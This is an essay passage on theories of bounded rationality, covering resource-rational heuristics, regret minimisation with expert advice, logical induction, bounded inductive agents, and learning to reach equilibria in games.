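In one experiment that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people chose among several bets on the colour of a ball from an urn. They knew how likely each colour was, but had to click on a grid to see what a bet would pay for a given colour. A computer had already derived the best strategies for different versions of the problem. When the stakes were low and one colour was much more likely than the rest, the best strategy was to look only at the payoffs for that colour and accept the first bet that paid enough. Nobody had described this strategy before. People in the experiment used it, specifically in the kinds of problem for which the computer had derived it.

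This is good evidence for the theory, because the calculation produced the strategy before anyone had looked for it in people. But the setting favors the theory, because clicking makes it obvious that each piece of information uses up resources, which people may not notice in ordinary thinking.

Lieder and Griffiths also report that, when planning several steps ahead, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, but their planning steps matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. The definition ranks programs by how well they perform, so these people came fairly close to its standard, even though it described how they planned correctly only about half the time.

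Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006), in *SSL*, studied whether people learn which strategy to use. Their participants repeatedly judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, using several facts about each, and found out after each judgement whether they were right. In one version, the best strategy was to decide by the most informative fact on which the companies differed. In another, it was better to weigh all the facts. With practice, people's judgements came to fit whichever strategy worked better in their version.

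So people can adjust their strategies to the task when they get immediate feedback on many similar decisions. Rieskamp and Otto explain this as people choosing among strategies they already have. But the statistics student had to learn a new one, and a doctor may never find out whether the diagnosis was right.

### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

A theorist with enough freedom to choose the penalty for time can justify almost any behavior. Suppose a man guesses at random, which takes him no time, and is right half the time. Guessing is worth 50 points, and it's the best of the three methods if the penalty is more than 30 points per second. A psychologist could therefore call the guesser, the quick thinker and the slow thinker all optimal by setting a different penalty for each.

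Icard replies that the penalty for time has to be the same for every strategy a person might use, which limits how far theorists can adjust it to fit the behaviour. Suppose a woman uses the quick method when a right answer is worth 100 points, and we explain this by saying that she loses 6 points for each second she takes. She should then switch to the slow method once a right answer is worth more than 120 points. If she still uses the quick method at 200, our explanation is wrong.

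We could rescue it by raising the penalty for each second of thinking above 10 points, and resource-rational analysis lets researchers revise their assumptions. Lieder and Griffiths tell them to stop once the assumptions are realistic, even if people's behaviour still doesn't match. This rule constrains researchers only when they have other evidence about the size of the penalty.

In some tasks, researchers know what people lose by thinking longer, so they don't have to guess. In one, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and earn points for correct answers in a limited time. A longer look leaves less time for later judgements. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen concluded in 2014 that people gather too much evidence before they answer such questions. People can therefore fall short of the theory's standard, in this case by thinking for too long, although psychologists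 more often accuse people of thinking too little.

The set of available strategies, H_B, is harder to specify than the costs. The economist Xavier Gabaix has a model of limited attention that predicts base-rate neglect, and one could use it to argue that the statistics student's answer of 90% was the best use of her attention. This argument could be right only if H_B is limited to the methods she had already learned. If H_B contains every method her brain could carry out, her answer was irrational, as it was under Thorstad's test of cognitive architecture.

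In one version of Lieder and Griffiths's formula, a heuristic only has to be the best one given what a person has learned about her environment and what evolution has built into her. They say they designed their approach as a tool for modelling the mind, not as a new standard for judging people. That claim is more modest than Lieder's redefinition of rationality, and the evidence supports it better.

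### Deciding how to decide

A person who wants to use the best method still has to choose it somehow. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can pick an amount directly, or she can first choose a way of deciding, such as asking a friend or using a spreadsheet. She could also think about how to choose between these methods, and then about how to think about that. Each new problem includes something the previous one left out, so it isn't clear which problem she really faces.

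Some economists have tried to solve the whole series at once. Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that the problems eventually settle into a final one, but this typically takes more levels than anyone could count, even with infinite time. No real saver faces a problem like that. Jon Elster suggested that a saver should stop at some level and take an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that she would have to decide what counts as good enough and which options to look at first, and people often deliberate about both.

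Icard answers that his formula is for someone assessing the agent from outside, and the agent doesn't have to calculate V. The best program may not include any step for deciding how long to think. Lieder and Griffiths similarly believe that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved the problem for most of our decisions. This stops the regress in the theory, but it doesn't help a saver decide whether to open the spreadsheet.

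Thorstad proposes treating a saver as facing several separate problems: how much to save, how to decide that, and perhaps how to choose a way of deciding. She faces a problem at a given level only if she has options there, which probably rules out all but the first few levels. Each problem has a best answer that doesn't depend on solving the others, and at the twelfth level that answer is presumably to do nothing. People also seem to manage their own thinking largely through feelings that take little effort, such as a sense that an answer is wrong.

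### Good methods that lead to bad choices

Thorstad's other paradox is that a sensible method can produce a choice that looks irrational. A woman who needs a hotel for a conference decides to take the first room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. Simon called this *satisficing*, or searching until something is good enough. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a mediocre one for nearly $150. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two side by side. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation costs more than it is worth.

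Simon avoided the paradox by calling a choice rational whenever appropriate deliberation produced it. Thorstad thinks this counts too many choices as rational. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, though the answer is 5. There is evidence that people who give the wrong answer often sense that they might be wrong. Accepting quick answers without checking them may still be a good general policy, since checking them all would take too much time. If so, 10 cents would be a rational answer by Simon's definition, which it clearly isn't.

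Others have lowered the standard, so that a choice is rational if it is good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote imagined a woman selling her house who could get a higher price with no extra delay or risk, but turns it down because the lower price satisfies her. Slote's view allows her choice to be rational. Thorstad can't see why it would be rational to refuse free money, which the woman could give to charity. He adds that when people see that they have made mistakes like this, they tend to take them back rather than defend them as good enough.

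His own solution is to judge the method and the choice separately, as he does with the pine and the birch, each by whether it is the best available at its own level. Satisficing may well have been the best way to look for a hotel, because a longer search would not have been worth the effort. But the effort of searching doesn't make the $150 room better than the $100 one, so booking the $150 room was irrational.

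Thorstad describes a mother who is so occupied with paying for food and electricity that she gives too little thought to a loan. She can't repay it, and her family loses its home. Her choice of loan was irrational, but she may have divided her attention as well as anyone could have. Someone who thinks people deserve help unless their own irrationality caused their troubles will treat her differently depending on whether they judge her choice of loan or how she divided her attention.

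If Thorstad is right, bounded optimality can at most define rational thinking. He judges actions by their expected utility, with no allowance for the effort of working it out. Russell and Subramanian judge only the program, so a mail sorter that runs the best one hasn't failed by their standard when it misdirects a letter. Thorstad's approach is more useful to the woman with the hotel booking because it judges her thinking and her action separately, so she can cancel the room without giving up her way of searching.

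### Who finds the program?

A best program exists for every machine of limited memory, but the definition doesn't identify it. For simple machines, a designer can find something close. In one of Russell and Subramanian's results, a learning procedure produces a method for each running time and estimates how good it is. If each method is within 2 points of the best for its running time, and each estimate is within 1 point of the truth, the finished program is within 4 points of the best possible. The errors in the estimates count twice because the designer may overrate the methods she uses and underrate the ones she rejects. But this learning happens outside the agent, before it starts work.

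Evolution has had much longer to work on human minds, but finding the best strategy for a task is often as hard as the task itself. Icard cites an argument by Patricia Rich and colleagues that this difficulty applies to evolution as much as to a person thinking. We might therefore expect minds to be good, but not the best that brains allow.

An agent can also search for a better model on its own. Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, describes a forecaster who has a finite set of models but can consider only two at once. She predicts with her current model, compares it with another, and keeps whichever is more probable given her prior and all her evidence. If one of the models is correct and she keeps coming back to every model, her forecasts eventually match those of an ideal Bayesian who uses the whole set. However, she has to remember all her past evidence to test each new model, and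 Laskey notes that real forecasters can't wait forever.

Training can build a rule of inference into a system without anyone programming it, as Pedro Ortega and colleagues explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). For example, a bag might hold two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. For each training sequence, someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly, and the system assigns probabilities to heads and tails before each toss. Its penalty for a toss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome. Training adjusts the system to lower its average penalty over a huge number of sequences.

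Consider the sequences that begin with heads. In 80% of them, the coin is one that favours heads, so the next toss is heads in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases. The average penalty is lowest if the system says 68%. An ideal Bayesian who knew about the bag would say the same, because the first toss raises the probability of a heads-favouring coin from 50% to 80%. In general, if θ is the coin and x_{<t} stands for the tosses before toss t, the prediction with the lowest average penalty is

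$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta)$$

Bayesian updating gives exactly this result when the prior is the mixture of coins used in training. The system doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule or even represent the coins separately. After training, its connections stay fixed, and only its memory of the current sequence changes as it receives more tosses.

The mathematics describes a system that reaches the lowest possible penalty, but a real one may not. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained neural networks on prediction and gambling tasks whose ideal solutions they could calculate. The networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents, and their internal states tracked much the same information. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks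 on the output of randomly generated computer programs, to bring their predictions closer to the kind AIXI uses. Larger networks generally did better.

A system trained this way also takes its prior from its training. Suppose a fair coin, which was never in the bag, lands heads 501 times and tails 500 times. The ideal prediction for a coin from the bag is still 68% heads, just as it was after a single head. No number of tosses will lead the system to conclude that the coin is fair. Training on a wider range of tasks can help. Allan Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained on enough different regression problems could solve new ones that a Bayesian with a prior limited to the training problems could not.

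Something similar may have happened to people, since evolution and childhood have exposed human brains to many kinds of tasks. That might explain why Körding and Wolpert's volunteers combined a blurry glimpse with past experience so well when they reached for a target. But natural selection favors minds that help produce descendants, and a mind can do that without predicting accurately.

A bounded-optimal agent has the best program for its machine from the start, much as the ideal agent has perfect rules of inference. That program may include ways of learning, but Russell and Subramanian left open how their definition applies to agents that learn. They expected that a learning agent whose program is too small for its world may never settle on one best version and will have to keep rewriting it. The statistics student rewrote her own program a little when she learned to use base rates. We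 can judge the change by how much better she does over the rest of her life, but she had to decide whether to accept her teacher's method long before anyone could know that.

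## Can rationality be defined by how well an agent learns to reason?

The statistics student improved the program her brain runs, though it isn't the best one for her brain. Demski wants a standard that limited agents can fully satisfy, and proposes to define rationality by this kind of improvement.

He compares this with what computer scientists mean by "optimal". No method that compares two names at a time can guarantee sorting 1,000 names in fewer than 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort, a common method that sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, never needs more than 8,977. An ordinary program can therefore nearly meet the computer scientists' standard, but no program comes close to the ideal agent.

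Demski has noticed that once theorists understand how to approximate an ideal, the ideal itself often matters less. He once designed an ideal way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and colleagues who studied how to approximate it found that the approximations had useful properties of their own. He also gives an exception, which involves the *complete class theorems*. According to these theorems, once an agent has made every change to its plans that would help in some circumstances and hurt in none, it chooses as if it had probabilities and maximised expected value. Demski thinks an agent can't just look for these harmless improvements and forget about probabilities, because such improvements are rare. A person who takes an umbrella is better off if it rains and slightly worse off if it doesn't, so she needs some idea of how likely rain is.

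### Following ten advisers

The simplest standard of this kind is low *regret*, which is how much worse a learner has done than the best fixed strategy in a comparison set would have done. Suppose a woman has ten advisers and follows one of them in each of 10,000 rounds. After each round she finds out how all ten pieces of advice would have turned out, and gives each a loss between 0 for the best possible outcome and 1 for the worst. If $\ell_t$ is her own loss in round t and $\ell_{i,t}$ is adviser i's, her regret after T rounds is

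$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{i,t}$$

She can keep this low with a simple method. She starts by giving each adviser a weight of 1. In each round she picks an adviser at random, with chances proportional to the weights, then multiplies each adviser's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where ℓ is that adviser's loss and η sets how fast she learns. With η at 0.043, the worst possible advice reduces an adviser's weight by about 4%, and perfect advice leaves it unchanged.

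To bound her regret, we can follow the total of the weights, which starts at 10. If the best adviser's losses add up to L*, his weight alone ends at $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so the total can't end any lower. But the total also falls whenever the advisers she is likely to follow do badly. In a round where her expected loss is $\ell_t$, it shrinks to at most $e^{-\eta \ell_t + \eta^2/8}$ times what it was. If L is her expected loss over all T rounds, then

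$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le 10\, e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$L - L^* \le \frac{\ln 10}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

With 10,000 rounds and η at 0.043, the right-hand side is about 107, so on average her total is at most about 107 worse than the best adviser's, or about 0.011 a round. Over a million rounds, with a smaller η, the bound is about 1,073, or 0.001 a round. With 1,000 advisers instead of ten, the bound for 10,000 rounds rises only to 186.

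This guarantee holds whatever the world is like. Even if every adviser is wrong about everything, the woman will do nearly as well as the least bad of them. She may still do badly, since if the best adviser loses 9,000, she may lose 9,107. She also can't learn anything from this method that none of her advisers knows.

She also has to choose at random. Suppose two of her advisers always disagree, and an opponent can predict which one she will follow and makes that one wrong every time. She then loses all 10,000 rounds. One of the two advisers was right at least half the time, so her regret is at least 5,000.

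### Prices for mathematical statements

Advice about mathematics is harder to score because we may never find out whether a conjecture is true, and a useful adviser may know only that two of your beliefs conflict. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) deals with this by replacing the advisers with traders.

On each day n, a reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. In the background, a slow but reliable process proves theorems one after another. *Traders* are programs that buy or sell shares based on the prices so far. They must be *efficient*, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

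Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof appears on day 20. By then the trader has spent $10, the most it ever has at risk. Its 20 shares are now worth $20, and it gains another 50 cents with each daily purchase. A reasoner who keeps offering that price will lose without limit.

To define this exactly, let $H_n$ be everything the trader holds after day n, including cash and debts. A "world" W marks every statement as true or false, respects the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with everything proved by day n. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if the set of values

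$$\{\, W(H_n) : n \ge 1,\ W \text{ agrees with the proofs up to day } n \,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader's possible losses are bounded and its possible gains aren't. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no efficient trader exploits.

A trader can make money without knowing what a statement is about. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation 45 cents, a trader can buy both for 85 cents and be sure of getting $1. The woman who thought rain was 80% likely and a dry day 40% likely could have lost money to the same kind of trade. The ideal agent never makes such mistakes, while a logical inductor can make them at first but has to stop, because otherwise some trader would grow rich by exploiting them.

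Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion by constructing one. Each day, the program adds the next trader from a list of all efficient traders. It gives each trader several budgets, so that none can lose more than a fixed amount, and combines all their orders into those of a single large firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list. The program then searches for prices at which the firm would gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true, and uses those prices as its beliefs for the day.

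Such prices might not exist if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling. For example, suppose a statement says of itself that its price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually as the price changes, so a trader who goes from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. With this rule, the inductor's price for such statements approaches 50 cents.

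### What it learns about pi

Savage's bettor gave each possible value of a remote digit of pi a probability of 1/10, which the axioms forbid. A logical inductor arrives at the same probability. Suppose that each day brings a new statement of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", about a digit much more remote than the last. The inductor's price for each day's new statement approaches 10 cents, provided that no method about as fast as the inductor can predict the digits. The digit's position must grow far faster than the day number n, because a program can calculate the nth digit in time only slightly more than proportional to n, so an efficient trader could work it out before trading on day n. Nobody knows a quick way to predict such remote digits, although their unpredictability hasn't been proved.

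If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share for each new digit. For every 1,000 shares, it would collect $150 and pay out about $100 as the proofs came in. To keep its possible losses bounded, it would have to wait for old bets to be settled before making too many new ones. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. Once the slow process proves what a digit is, the price of the statement about that digit moves to $1 or $0.

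*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates another result with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs, and Hardy checked them. In the example, the formulas are all true but take longer and longer to prove, say one day for the first, ten for the second and a hundred for the third. After checking enough of them, Hardy would begin to trust new ones long before he could prove them. A logical inductor does the same with any series of theorems that an efficient program can generate. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying each new theorem cheaply and waiting for the proof.

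The same reasoning shows that each of the inductor's probabilities approaches a fixed value. If the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could make more than 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. In the limit, the probabilities also satisfy the axioms of probability, with theorems at 100% and contradictions at 0%. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that others had said a good reasoner about mathematics should have. They designed their inductor to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and the other ten follow from those two.

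This is closer to what happened to the statistics student than anything in the standard theory. In a logical inductor, a trader that uses base rates makes money from one that ignores them, and so gains more influence over the prices.

### Promises and tests

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) apply a similar idea to decisions. Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in each round.

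Let $a_t$ be the agent's estimate in round t, $r_t$ its reward and $h_t$ what hypothesis h promises. To count as a *bounded inductive agent*, it must meet two conditions. First, in the long run its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - r_t) \le 0$$

Secondly, it needs a good reason to keep ignoring any hypothesis that promises more than the agent itself expects. For every hypothesis h, either $h_t > a_t$ in only finitely many rounds, or there is a set M of rounds in which the agent did what h recommended and the record

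$$\sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

falls without limit as T runs through the rounds where h promises more than the agent expects. If a hypothesis promises 0.8 and delivers 0.5 on average, its record falls by 0.3 per test, to about −30 after a hundred tests. The agent may then go on rejecting it, but it has to keep testing it occasionally.

Neither condition constrains an agent much by itself. For example, an agent meets the first if it always makes poor choices and expects poor results. Oesterheld and colleagues use an example about pi to show how the two work together. In each round, the agent can take a known, fixed amount x or receive the value of a digit far along in the binary expansion of pi, which is 0 or 1.

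One hypothesis always recommends taking x and promises a reward of x. Taking x always gives that reward, so the agent can't have a reason to reject the hypothesis for ever, and its estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends taking the digit and promises 0.49. The digits average 0.5 and the agent can't predict them, so following this hypothesis earns slightly more than promised, and the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. Similar hypotheses with promises closer to 0.5 raise this minimum towards 0.5. The agent therefore has to expect at least 0.5 or x, whichever is larger. By the first condition, it also has to earn that much on average, which it can do only by taking x in nearly every round where x is above 0.5 and the digit in nearly every round where x is below 0.5. If x is 0.6 half the time and 0.3 otherwise, this earns an average of 0.55 a round,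 compared with 0.45 for always taking x and 0.5 for always taking the digit.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two guarantees that generalise the example. If the agent can efficiently find an option in each round that is certain to give at least some amount of reward, its long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. If it can efficiently find an option with a random reward and work out the mean, its long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. The second guarantee also covers rewards that aren't random but that the agent can't predict, such as the digits. An agent that faces only gambles it can evaluate therefore learns, by checking promises, to do as well as if it always maximised expected reward, which is the rule built into the ideal agent.

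A program can do this by holding an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much go broke, but all of them get a small allowance each round, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually afford another try. The allowance shrinks over time, which makes tests of bad hypotheses rare but never ends them. For example, the allowance in round n could be 1/n for the first hypothesis on the list, a quarter of that for the second, a ninth for the third, and so on. The first would get about 9.8 in total over the first 10,000 rounds and only 4.6 more over the next 990,000.

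The agent always needs a little more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different one and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it. An agent can therefore fully meet this standard, but only for hypotheses simpler than itself.

### When low regret means less money

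For these agents, only the rewards they actually receive matter. Regret also depends on what they would have received for choosing differently, and that comparison can mislead an agent when something predicts its choices. Suppose a machine offers you 50 cents or the contents of a box, and it has put a dollar in the box only if it predicts that you will take the 50 cents. If its predictions are always right, you get nothing whenever you take the box. Yet your regret is 50 cents whichever you choose, because the other option would have given you 50 cents more. A bounded inductive agent learns to take the 50 cents because doing so always yields the promised reward.

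The same reasoning helps Emmy, who couldn't calculate the expected utility of taking five dollars because she was certain to take ten. She doesn't need to know what would happen if she took the five. A hypothesis that recommends taking the ten and predicts a reward of ten dollars will always be right.

People who study regret usually assume that the agent can toss a coin that nobody can predict, which makes low regret possible again. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on having a coin. They also give a case in which low regret is a bad goal even for an agent that has one. The machine estimates the probability p that you will choose the first of two boxes. It puts 25 + 50p cents in the first box and 25 + 75p cents in the second. If you are certain to choose the first, you get 75 cents but could have had a dollar. If you are certain to choose the second, both boxes contain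 25 cents and you have nothing to regret. A learner that minimised regret would therefore choose the second box and get 50 cents less than if it were certain to choose the first.

Philosophers have argued about cases like this since Robert Nozick published one called *Newcomb's problem* in 1969. Some would defend choosing the second box, because once the machine has filled the boxes, the second never contains less than the first. The disagreement matters here because two learners can each satisfy a sensible-looking standard and learn to do opposite things.

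### Learning to play against another learner

Other people predict us too, though less accurately than the machine. Game theorists traditionally use a *Nash equilibrium* to describe what ideal players do. This is a set of strategies such that no player would gain by changing only her own. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing. Going while the other waits is worth 1, waiting is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10. In one equilibrium, the first driver always goes and the second always waits, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, each goes with probability 1/11, and both average 0. Because there is more than one equilibrium, two perfectly rational drivers who know all this still don't know what to do.

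A traffic light solves the problem. Each driver does best by obeying it as long as the other does, and if it is green for each half the time, each gets an average payoff of 0.5. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, because a signal coordinates the players' actions.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that learners can reach such an equilibrium without a light. Each player forecasts what the other will do and chooses the best reply. The forecasts have to be *calibrated*. For example, in the rounds when she says there is a 70% chance that he will wait, he must wait about 70% of the time. In every round in which she went, going was the best reply to her forecast. Since her forecasts matched what he did on average in those rounds, going was also her best action on average against his actual behaviour. If the same is true of every action and both players, their play has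 the defining property of a correlated equilibrium, with the history of the game in place of the light. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found in 2000 that players can get there without making forecasts, by switching more often to actions that would have served them better in the past.

Demski considers these learning rules more basic than the equilibria. They describe what a player should do now, against an opponent who may not be playing any equilibrium. He adds that if limited agents had no plausible way to reach an equilibrium, there would be little reason to call that equilibrium rational.

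However, calibration is a weak kind of foresight. If someone alternates strictly between heads and tails, a forecast of 50% heads every time is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern. Prediction is also difficult when players are trying to predict each other. In 1997 John Nachbar showed, roughly, that if players in a repeated game can learn to predict a reasonably varied set of strategies, their own best replies tend to fall outside that set. Foster and H. Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games, rational players who don't know each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use.

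The game of *matching pennies* gives some idea of why. Two players, a woman and a man, each show heads or tails. She wins if the coins match, and he wins if they differ. If she thinks he is even slightly more likely to show heads, her best reply is to show heads every time. If he can predict that, he will show tails every time, and her forecast will be wrong. Their forecasts can both be right only if each player chooses at random, with exactly even odds, but a player who expects the other to do that has no reason to do the same.

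Two bounded inductive agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the present round. Low-regret learners, by contrast, end up cheating, because cheating gives a higher reward whatever the other player does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if two cooperators get 0.7 each and two cheaters get 0.3 each, a pair of bounded inductive agents can settle on practically any pattern of play that gives each of them more than 0.3.

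This includes patterns that give them 0.31, so the criterion permits cooperation without favouring it. The proof also depends on when the agents run their tests. A hypothesis that recommends cheating must be tested, but the agents in the proof test it only in rounds when the other player also cheats. It then earns 0.3, which is less than it predicted, so it fails the test. The agents therefore never learn from these tests what cheating would earn against a player who cooperates.

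### Guarantees for an endless life

The woman with ten advisers has a guarantee for 10,000 rounds, but nearly everything that Garrabrant, Oesterheld and their colleagues prove holds only in the limit. If we replace a bounded inductive agent's first trillion choices with foolish ones, it still meets both conditions, because they depend only on long-run behaviour. The same is true of a logical inductor's prices. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate either standard, so we could watch the statistics student for her whole life without finding out whether she satisfies them. Demski asked for a standard that limited agents can fully satisfy, but these two are too easy to satisfy for any agent that dies.

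Better mathematics can only partly fix this, because there is no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor needs. Suppose a program could tell us, for any statement and any margin, a day by which the inductor's price would be within that margin of $1 if the statement were a theorem. We could then find out whether any statement was a theorem by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that was too low on a day when a theorem's price would have to be high. One search would have to succeed, because a theorem's price approaches $1 and every other statement's price settles below $1. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem.

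The inductor would need a very long time in any case. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". It adds one trader a day, so if its list runs from the shortest programs to the longest, a trader with a 100-bit program could join around day $10^{30}$. The universe is about $5 \times 10^{12}$ days old. Users also can't make the inductor work on an important question first, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

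Choices that people make only once are a further difficulty. A person chooses a career or a spouse a few times at most, and neither theory applies to a single bet on a single digit of pi. Some mistakes also leave no chance to choose again. An agent that keeps testing hypotheses would not stay trapped as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior, because it would eventually test a hypothesis that recommended departing from the prescribed course. But if departing really led to hell, a single test would ruin the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that there is always another decision and that the agent cares only about the present one. By their standard, the agent should test a hypothesis that recommends eating an unknown mushroom and promises a delicious meal, though most people would not think it worth testing.

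### Getting something right the first time

Demski once wrote that "learning-theoretic agents" don't get things right on the first try, and contrasted them with agents that can practise in thought. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of chess can work through many games in her head and improve before she first plays an opponent. Demski thinks a theory of rationality should explain how reasoning about imaginary cases helps with real ones, much as it should explain why predicting the world helps an agent act in it.

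Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, objected that there is no such kind of agent, only agents, some of which have good learning properties. If learning theory proves that a property is impossible, no agent can have it, including one that uses logic. She added that the chess player must have learned the rules from somewhere. Demski agreed, but said that once the player knows the rules, she is limited by her time to think, not by the number of games she has played.

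Kosoy suggested a way to make this precise, using a learner connected to a computer that can run any program for a while. From a small amount of experience, the learner finds a short program that describes its surroundings well but runs too slowly to help with decisions. In its spare time, it discovers that a longer, faster program always gives the same answers, and from then on it can act well. Learning the longer program from experience alone would have taken far more observations. The statistics student could do something similar. Counting 10,000 imaginary people is easy to understand but slow. If she uses made-up examples to check that multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same results, she can use the faster method on her first real patient.

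I think Kosoy is right about the phrase, since a bound on regret constrains how well an agent does but not how it thinks. Demski's question still matters, though, because we want to know which agents can do well at something new. The answer depends partly on what counts as the same kind of problem. A woman choosing a pension for the first time has already made many decisions about money and many on the advice of strangers. She may have done well at one kind and badly at the other. Theorists usually start from a given series of problems, while she has to work out which of her past experiences are relevant.

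Demski and Kosoy both value hypotheses that describe only part of the world, as all of Emmy's must. In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for learners that use such hypotheses, which only narrow down what might happen. They didn't address how much computing these learners would need.

### Do people learn like this?

Oesterheld and colleagues say that neither their theory nor regret minimisation applies directly to humans. Still, both resemble an old idea in psychology, the *law of effect*, proposed by the same Thorndike who found so little transfer between tasks. Under this law, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. In 1998, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth tested a simple model of this sort on all the experiments they could find in which people had played a game like matching pennies at least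 100 times. The model predicted people's choices better than the equilibrium did.

The law of effect isn't a good standard of rationality by itself, because what someone learns from it depends on when they try each option. Suppose each round offers several sums of money. One rule is to take the largest. Another is to take the smallest sum above 50 cents, or the largest if none is above 50 cents. Someone who happens to use the first rule only when all the sums are small, and the second only when some are large, will get more money from the second and come to prefer it. Similarly, a doctor who tries a good new drug only on her sickest patients can end up rejecting it.

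Oesterheld and colleagues solve this with promises. The first rule can promise whatever the largest sum on offer is, and it will always keep that promise. Likewise, the doctor could estimate how well the old treatment would have worked for each patient and judge the new one against that estimate. People do something like this when they say a student did well considering her background, but not reliably, as shown by the readers who credited Latin with higher test scores.

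People can also learn faster than the woman does with her ten advisers. If one adviser does better than another by 0.5 in every round and η is 0.043, she needs about 107 rounds to give him ten times the other's weight. The student changed her method after one explanation, because she could see why counting people gave the right answer. A logical inductor takes account of proofs, but it gives a trader influence only for making money, and it finds good traders by going through all of them. Demski says that logical induction helped him understand how mathematicians can reasonably believe a conjecture before anyone proves it, but that people must be doing it some other way, because logical induction is far too slow for a brain.

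### The part that doesn't learn

Like Cherniak's minimal agent, all of these learners have some rationality that they didn't acquire by reasoning. The woman with ten advisers can change her mind about all of them, but she always updates their weights with the same formula. The auction and the market also have fixed rules. A logical inductor might learn to reason with most of statistics, including base rates and regression to the mean, but it would still set its prices by the same procedure it used on the first day.

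These learning agents have much less built in than the ideal agent. None of them starts out knowing all of mathematics or with a true hypothesis about the world, and the logical inductor doesn't even start out coherent. But their designers still have to make some of the same choices, such as which traders or hypotheses to allow and in what order to list them. Two logical inductors with different lists can disagree for an arbitrarily long time before their guarantees take effect, just as two AIXIs can disagree if they measure simplicity with different universal Turing machines. In theory, a bad list is less serious than a dogmatic prior because its effects wear off. But for a learner with eighty years to live, it could be just as bad, and she would have to notice that something was wrong with the rule, because following it more carefully wouldn't fix the problem.

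## Can an agent question the rules it reasons by?

People have sometimes noticed that a rule of reasoning was wrong even when everyone was following it correctly. In 1494 the mathematician Luca Pacioli proposed that two gamblers who have to abandon a game should divide the stakes in proportion to the rounds each has won. Niccolò Tartaglia objected in 1556 that under this rule, if the players stopped after one round, its winner would take everything, however many rounds were left. He doubted that mathematics could settle how to divide the stakes.

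In 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat settled how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Suppose two evenly matched players have each staked 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and play stops at 2–1. The player who is behind could have won only by taking the next two rounds, which had a one in four chance. The leader should therefore get three quarters of the stakes, or 48 coins. Pacioli's rule, which divides the stakes in proportion to rounds won, would give her about 43.

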